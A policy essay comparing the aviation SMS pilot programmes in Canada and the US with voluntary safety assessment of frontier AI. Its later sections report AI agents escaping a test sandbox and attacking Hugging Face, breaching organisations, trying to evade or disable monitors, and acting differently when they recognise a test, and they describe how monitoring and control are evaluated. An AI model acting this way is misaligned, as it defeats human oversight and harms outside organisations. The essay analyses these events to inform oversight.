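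The board's investigation of Ornge, an air ambulance operator in Ontario, shows that more frequent inspections would not have solved everything. Transport Canada had inspected Ornge's helicopter operation frequently and in detail before one of its helicopters crashed at Moosonee on 31 May 2013, killing two pilots and two paramedics. Inspectors found problems but believed that a corrective action plan was the only suitable tool for a willing operator, and they gave too little thought to whether Ornge was able to fix them. The FAA showed similar patience with Southwest over its weight and balance errors.

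In 2017 a House of Commons committee heard sharply divided evidence about SMS. It recommended that all commercial operators have an SMS and that Transport Canada also carry out more on-site inspections, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Committee Recommends SMS for All Canadian Commercial Operators* (2017). That would meet much of the unions' objection without giving up SMS, provided the department could find enough inspectors.

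### The smaller operators

Transport Canada had planned to extend SMS to small operators, including air taxis and commuter airlines, in March 2009. Flight schools and aircraft manufacturers were to follow by the end of 2010. In 2009 it postponed SMS for the remaining sectors, partly to give companies more time to prepare, and by 2016 it had put the transition plan on hold.

The rule did not cover Ornge's helicopter operation, which had begun building an SMS voluntarily. In June 2016 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended that Transport Canada require an SMS of every commercial operator. The department agreed in principle and promised an 18-month policy review. Almost ten years later, it expected to publish draft rules in 2027 that would update the existing requirements and cover certain design and manufacturing companies. It was still assessing the risks for small operators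 and had no date for a rule covering them. In March 2026 the board rated the response partly satisfactory.

The department's main defence is that the airlines already covered account for about 95 per cent of passenger miles. For most travellers that is a good argument, but most accidents happen elsewhere. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Safety management* (2025) gives these figures for January 2010 to June 2025:

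| Operators | SMS required? | Accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Yes | 90 | 13 |
| Air taxi, commuter and aerial work | No | 766 | 221 |
| Flight training units | No | 319 | 21 |

These counts are weak evidence that an SMS prevents accidents. They are not rates per flight, and small operators often use smaller aircraft and more basic airfields, which would be true under any rule. The board also made findings about safety management in 27 aviation investigations over this period. Of these, 17 involved operators outside the SMS requirement and ten did not. The board wants a rule for companies without an SMS, and it wants companies that have one to show that it works.

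Voluntary adoption has only partly filled the gap. Many small operators are building simplified systems, but Transport Canada does not monitor whether they are effective. Business aircraft operators were required to have an SMS but could implement it at their own pace. After a business jet touched down short of the runway at Fox Harbour, Nova Scotia, in 2007, investigators found that many such operators lacked a fully working SMS, according to Wings' *Managing our safety risks*. The jet's operator had not properly assessed the risks of adding that type of aircraft. Like many US participants, these companies had started work on an SMS but had no deadline for finishing it.

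### The two sequences compared

| Stage | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before the rule | Pilot projects after 1999 | Pilot project from 2007, with 77 of 83 airlines by 2014 |
| Rule in force | May 2005 | March 2015 |
| Time allowed for a complete SMS | About 40 months | 36 months |
| First training for inspectors | Most by 2005 | About 70 per cent by late 2013 |
| Small commercial operators | No date for a rule | Charter operators by May 2027 |

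Most of the problems with inspectors occurred in both Canada and the United States. Both regulators taught their inspectors SMS concepts before the inspectors had much chance to judge a working system. Both had trouble keeping enough inspectors and missed planned inspections, and some inspectors in each country trusted a cooperative company for too long. The long voluntary period in the United States did not prevent these problems there.

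The voluntary program probably spared the FAA some of the crowding that Transport Canada experienced. Canadian inspectors had to take 74 companies through the early phases together while keeping up their ordinary work. The FAA spread its help over more than seven years, but it still rushed to accept Southwest's system.

The FAA could also learn from Canada's experience, whereas Transport Canada had no precedent to follow, so some of what looks like a benefit of the voluntary programme may have come from the FAA acting after Canada. GAO used information from both regulators to describe how an inspector's job changes under SMS.

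Large Canadian airlines were due to have a complete SMS almost a decade before their American counterparts. If the systems prevent accidents, US passengers went without some of that protection while the US waited to require them.

The comparison can't show how much the order of events mattered. Canada's industry is smaller, and its 74 companies included maintenance firms as well as airlines. Transport Canada's regional offices reported through their own directors to the deputy minister, which may explain some of the inconsistency between regions that the auditors found. The audits also measured different things, since Canadian auditors mostly counted inspections and checked files, while the US inspector general reopened individual decisions about risk. An equally close look at a Canadian airline's risk ratings might have found the same faults as at American Airlines, or far fewer.

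## How well the airline experience fits frontier AI

Canadian and US regulators ran trials with airlines before their SMS rules took effect. Frontier AI is now in something like that trial period. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish frontier safety frameworks, and in late 2026 they agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, though no law required it. If the airline experience carries over, this work should leave the companies and their future overseers better prepared for a mandate.

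### The case for starting before the law

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the most direct argument that developers should write safety cases even though there is no settled method for writing or judging them, because the attempts will produce the methods. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and support the claim with tests of what people can do with and without the model.

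*From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that detailed rules would discourage them from trying. But it predicts that market pressure will make them spend too little on safety. On this view, voluntary safety work is a way to find out what the law should eventually require.

Assessors also need practice, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had more than most. When it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it read unredacted internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. In an exercise it reported in March 2026, METR attacked the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, and found several new vulnerabilities (METR, 2026). It thought none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage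 risk report, and some now have patches.

METR then studied OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic together. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which an AI pursues its own goals inside the company.

METR's staff got better practice than most FAA inspectors in one respect, because they set out to find weaknesses in a system that looked sound. The airline evidence also supports the argument that voluntary programs help companies prepare for a mandate, since participating airlines had already appointed managers and written plans when the mandate came.

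*Safety cases for frontier AI* cautions that decision-makers should not rely on early safety cases until the methods are sturdier, and that regulators may want to wait until they can say what they expect. The FAA accepted Boeing's SMS before it worked on the factory floor, which illustrates the risk of a regulator endorsing a system too early.

### Earlier comparisons with aviation

Most people who have held up aviation as a model for AI have focused on how it shares information. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposed a confidential database where people who work on AI could report ethical concerns. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025), Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, urged AI companies to share safety data as airlines do.

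*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from voluntary safety measures in aviation and four from nuclear power. It concludes that such measures can play an important part in governing frontier AI.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) relies more on compulsion. It proposes a government agency that could obtain whatever it needed to find the root cause of an AI incident and then force the company to change its security. The proposal is based partly on how the FAA makes rules after NTSB investigations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also cites aviation sources, including the 2020 law that led to the expert review of Boeing.

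Few people, if any, seem to have applied the SMS pilot project itself to AI, so the comparison below is new and critics have not yet responded to it.

The doubts about the broader analogy mostly concern safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that people use the models for almost anything and that even developers do not understand how they work internally. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on safety engineering and law, and aims to rethink the foundations of frontier AI safety cases.

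These doubts matter less for a comparison with SMS. To run an SMS, an airline has to look for hazards, act on them and check the result, but it does not have to prove that flying is safe. An AI company can take the same steps with a model it only partly understands. Its staff will have difficulty rating risks, though, because they have little experience from which to estimate how likely a harmful event is.

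### A common standard

Every airline in the pilot project worked from ICAO's twelve elements, so the FAA could compare very different companies on one scale. The AI companies' frameworks resemble one another but aren't based on a common text. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early ones. All three set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards fell short and scheduled tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, but they expressed only an intention to explore outside oversight.

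Each company can also rewrite its own framework. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. An airline in the pilot project could not drop one of the twelve elements and still reach level three.

New laws are bringing the frameworks closer together. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that US states and other countries still disagree on key definitions and on which companies and models to cover.

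Assessors have even less guidance. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* acknowledged that there were no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI told critics the same thing in November. One exception is AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. The research nonprofit Transluce plans to use it when describing the terms of its work at OpenAI.

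Companies would also have to agree on how to tell when a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own scores, which come from its internal code. The number of aircraft an airline has is a much simpler basis for deciding what its SMS must contain.

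The lack of a standard is therefore a serious gap, but companies could fill part of it soon by agreeing on a list of processes like ICAO's, without first settling how much risk is too much.

### Binding rules underneath

An airline's SMS supplemented aviation rules that applied regardless of what its own risk analysis concluded. Frontier AI has few rules of this kind. OpenAI now thinks responsible companies should train frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It restructured its research systems so that models run in sandboxes, which restrict what they can reach, on machines cut off from the internet. This rule is clear and an inspector could check it, but it is a company policy that competitors do not have to follow.

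OpenAI adopted the policy after a serious failure. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Later, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot. An aviation regulator would treat repeated failures of the same barrier as a reason to make a rule.

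General law still applies to AI companies. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet. A lawsuit can lead to punishment for past failures, but it does not set out which barriers a company's engineers should build or an assessor should check.

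Without detailed rules, safety depends much more on a company's own risk judgement. If Southwest's analysis was wrong, inspectors could still rely on the requirement for accurate weight figures. If an AI company wrongly concludes that its sandbox is secure, an assessor may have nothing to cite except the company's own framework. The airlines' SMS pilot project was a safer experiment because the older protections stayed in place even if an airline's SMS was weak.

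### Assessors' access and powers

Each airline had an FAA certificate management team with a legal right to look at its records, and the FAA could ground aircraft. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, but only by agreement with the developers, and it cannot order them to stop.

The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models by demanding documents, evaluating models, restricting or withdrawing them from the European market, and imposing fines. These powers are probably a weaker check on a training run than on a release, since the company may never release the resulting model.

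That matters because the 2026 incidents happened before release. Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it uses a model. Apollo sells external testing, so it has an interest in wider access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

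In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar commitment, and in October it began giving a METR team that access, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

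| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
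| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, welcomed the work and thought the four assessors were credible choices, but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's September promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointing out that no assessor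 can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to others and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. If that assessment goes ahead with wider access, the November terms will look like a reasonable first stage. Otherwise, Altman's promise will resemble Boeing's 2015 pledge to implement its SMS, which had no completion date.

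Assessors would need time and people as well as access. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability.

METR's team at Anthropic faces a similar problem of scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and contrasted them with the teams of resident examiners inside large banks. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both can be right, since six researchers can find faults even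 if they cannot show that the rest of the company is sound.

Funding for assessors is growing quickly. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation. But an assessor that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to be lenient. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which the House of Representatives once proposed for FAA inspectors.

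None of the assessors can halt a training run, but companies have stopped or delayed their own work. OpenAI paused training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, and Anthropic put off the initial training of new models for six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. These decisions count for more than a written policy because they slowed the companies down. But an outsider who thought a pause should last longer could only publish an objection or appeal to the company's board.

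### The prospect of a mandate

Most airlines joined the pilot project after Congress had ordered a rule. In AI, California has a transparency law, the EU can enforce its AI Act, and Illinois will require audits from 2028, but Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

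The experience of airlines and airports suggests that AI companies will probably appoint staff, write frameworks and run pilot programs, because any likely law would require these. They may put off more expensive work, such as giving auditors access to their internal messages, until they know whether a law will require it and who will be allowed to look. Even a proposed rule led few airports to build an SMS, and a general call for regulation is a weaker incentive than a proposed rule, including when the call comes from the companies themselves.

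Those calls have become more specific. Around the beginning of December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. According to InfoCom, they did not specify how anyone would enforce this or what role governments should play. OpenAI also argued that common standards would keep cautious companies from losing ground to less cautious competitors.

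Competition makes the prospect of a binding rule more important for AI than it was for airlines. An SMS cost an airline a small share of its revenue and did not ground its aircraft, whereas a pause in training delays an AI company's product. OpenAI complained that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company in that position might do useful voluntary safety work for a while, but it has a strong reason to stop if its rivals do not do the same.

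Public pressure could partly substitute for a statute. OpenAI announced its assessors while it faced the California lawsuit and criticism over Hugging Face, and it tied the assessments to the accord. This pressure can fade when news coverage does, whereas the airlines had a date published in the Federal Register.

### Protection for shared evidence

Airlines had partial legal protection for the SMS data they gave the FAA. No equivalent protection covers a frontier AI company's hazard records as a whole, so each company and its assessor negotiate their own terms.

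Under the terms at OpenAI, for example, the company sees Transluce's report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control, can tell readers if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will list the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose that.

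These arrangements let assessors see more than OpenAI would be willing to publish, but they also leave the company with a good deal of control over the evidence. The FAA was represented on the committees that reviewed ASAP reports, whereas an OpenAI employee who tells Apollo about a hazard depends on OpenAI to confirm it.

NPR reports that OpenAI has fired three people who worked on safety, but does not establish why. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they might also make colleagues hesitate to talk to an assessor.

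If prosecutors or plaintiffs can count a company's recorded incidents, the company also has a reason to record fewer of them or to keep outsiders away from the records. Airlines had the same worry, and Congress did not resolve it. AI companies have a good reason for some secrecy that airlines lacked, because a description of how an agent escaped could help someone else's agent escape. Sharing records with an outside assessor also carries a security risk. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an assessor that holds several companies' secrets would be an attractive target.

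Companies that compete closely may share little even if the law protects them. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) examined why self-driving car companies are reluctant to share safety-critical data. It cites aviation's standard formats and non-punitive reporting as evidence that software for exchanging data needs organisations and habits to support it. AI companies are probably more like the car companies than the airlines, because their records reveal how they build their products, whereas an airline's report of a near miss on the ground revealed very little about its business.

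### Operating data on known hazards

An airline's analysts can count steep banks across thousands of similar flights. AI companies can collect even more data. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models across most deployment settings, including all internal use where a model can operate tools. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also recommends storing transcripts of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, so investigators can rely on them.

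There is therefore enough data, but a count of violations can be hard to interpret. Suppose a company records a million agent sessions a month, and in ten of them an agent tries to get around a restriction. An automatic monitor catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless sessions. The company's staff receive about 1,008 alerts, of which eight are real. If the next model produces four real alerts, the agents may be behaving better, or they may have become better at avoiding the monitor. To find out which, the company would have to plant known violations and see how many the monitor catches.

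Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI tested its monitors in October against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. METR's March exercise at Anthropic had a similar purpose. These tests are the closest AI equivalent to checking whether anyone still walks beside the wing of a jet under tow.

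An important difference from flight data is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas carrying a recorder does not change how an aircraft flies. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useful only as long as the model writes down what it intends to do. OpenAI advises developers to track how often models recognise tests. It also advises them to keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning, so that training does not teach models to hide it.

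Many of the hazards are also new. Before July 2026, few assessors would have started a checklist with the risk of hundreds of isolated agents joining an attack on another company. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the attack, acknowledged that there were no good ways to understand what AI agents were doing when many of them worked together. The reactive work at level two of the pilot project would help with sandbox escapes and attempts to cheat on tests, but much less with failures that nobody has seen yet.

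### The pace of change

Airlines' aircraft and routes changed during the seven years of the pilot project, but a hazard found in 2008 was usually still a hazard in 2014. Frontier AI models change faster. METR's 2025 review at Anthropic drew on its earlier tests of Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and by March 2026 METR was examining monitoring in connection with Opus 4.6.

Methods for assessing frontier AI may go out of date, as well as the models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* expects early cases to argue that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. Once models pass that point, a developer has to argue that its controls would prevent the harm or that the model reliably behaves well, and the paper found no established methods for supporting either claim. An assessor who had spent two years learning to judge the first kind of argument would then need different skills,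 just as mistakes were becoming more dangerous. By contrast, the airlines that reached level four in the pilot project were still using the risk analysis they had learned at level two.

Fast AI development has the advantage of making each practice round much shorter. METR went from reading documents at Anthropic to attacking its monitoring and then working inside the company in roughly a year. Many airlines took that long to finish and validate a single plan. How often assessors see a system fail probably matters more than how many years they spend near it, and AI assessors could quickly see more failures than the FAA's inspectors have.

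Turning experience into guidance is slower, and AI assessors cannot take as long over it as the FAA did. A company could give them some more time by slowing down, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, but Anthropic's six-week delay was no longer than Transluce's first pilot.

### Design features worth copying

**Staged levels.** In the pilot project, an airline could see from its level, one of four, what to do next. OpenAI's models go through similar stages, and must pass safety reviews to move from research to employee use and then to public release. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, for each model. A scheme for companies could begin by comparing a company's framework with a common list of processes. At the second level, the company would show that it handles known hazards, such as agents escaping a sandbox. At the third, it would have to analyse each major training run before starting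 it, and at the fourth, prove to an outsider that its controls work.

Each level would need a deadline, since airlines without one could stay at level one for years. A level would also have to apply only to named models, training runs and uses, and lapse when any of these changed substantially. OpenAI's safety case guidelines, for example, cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model. Otherwise, a customer could easily assume that an AI company's "level three" covered its current model when the company had reached that level with last year's.

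In the pilot project, the FAA staff who checked an airline's plan belonged to the agency that would later enforce the rule. In AI, nonprofits and private companies are getting most of the practice at this kind of checking. If Illinois or the European Commission gives the legal job to someone else, much of what METR and Apollo have learned might not reach the new overseer. Government staff could work alongside these evaluators now, with the AI developers' consent, and read early safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that nuclear regulators commonly comment on drafts throughout development.

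This would take money, security clearance and a place to keep the records for longer than the FAA kept its enforcement files on Boeing. It would also need a separation that the FAA lacked, so that the official who helped a company write its safety case is not the only one to judge it. A second team should re-examine a sample of the cases without seeing the first team's conclusions. Cases where the two teams disagreed would be especially useful for training new assessors, because they would show where experienced ones find a weak argument convincing.

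The FAA told the public only the general kinds of gap that airlines in the pilot project were finding. AI companies could publish a more detailed list of their gaps, and would need to, because outsiders have no regulator's verdict to rely on. The public currently knows that METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring but cannot see most of them, because METR gave its 26-page report to Anthropic and a redacted version to some of its own staff.

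Some of that secrecy is sensible while a vulnerability is open. A company could publish the type of gap at once and the details after fixing it, and an assessor could confirm that the description is fair. The law would have to let a company list a gap without an automatic penalty, while still allowing action against a company that left the gap open. A company might write that its monitoring does not yet cover agents that start other agents, that its head of security must close the gap by March, and that an outside team will try to exploit it in April.
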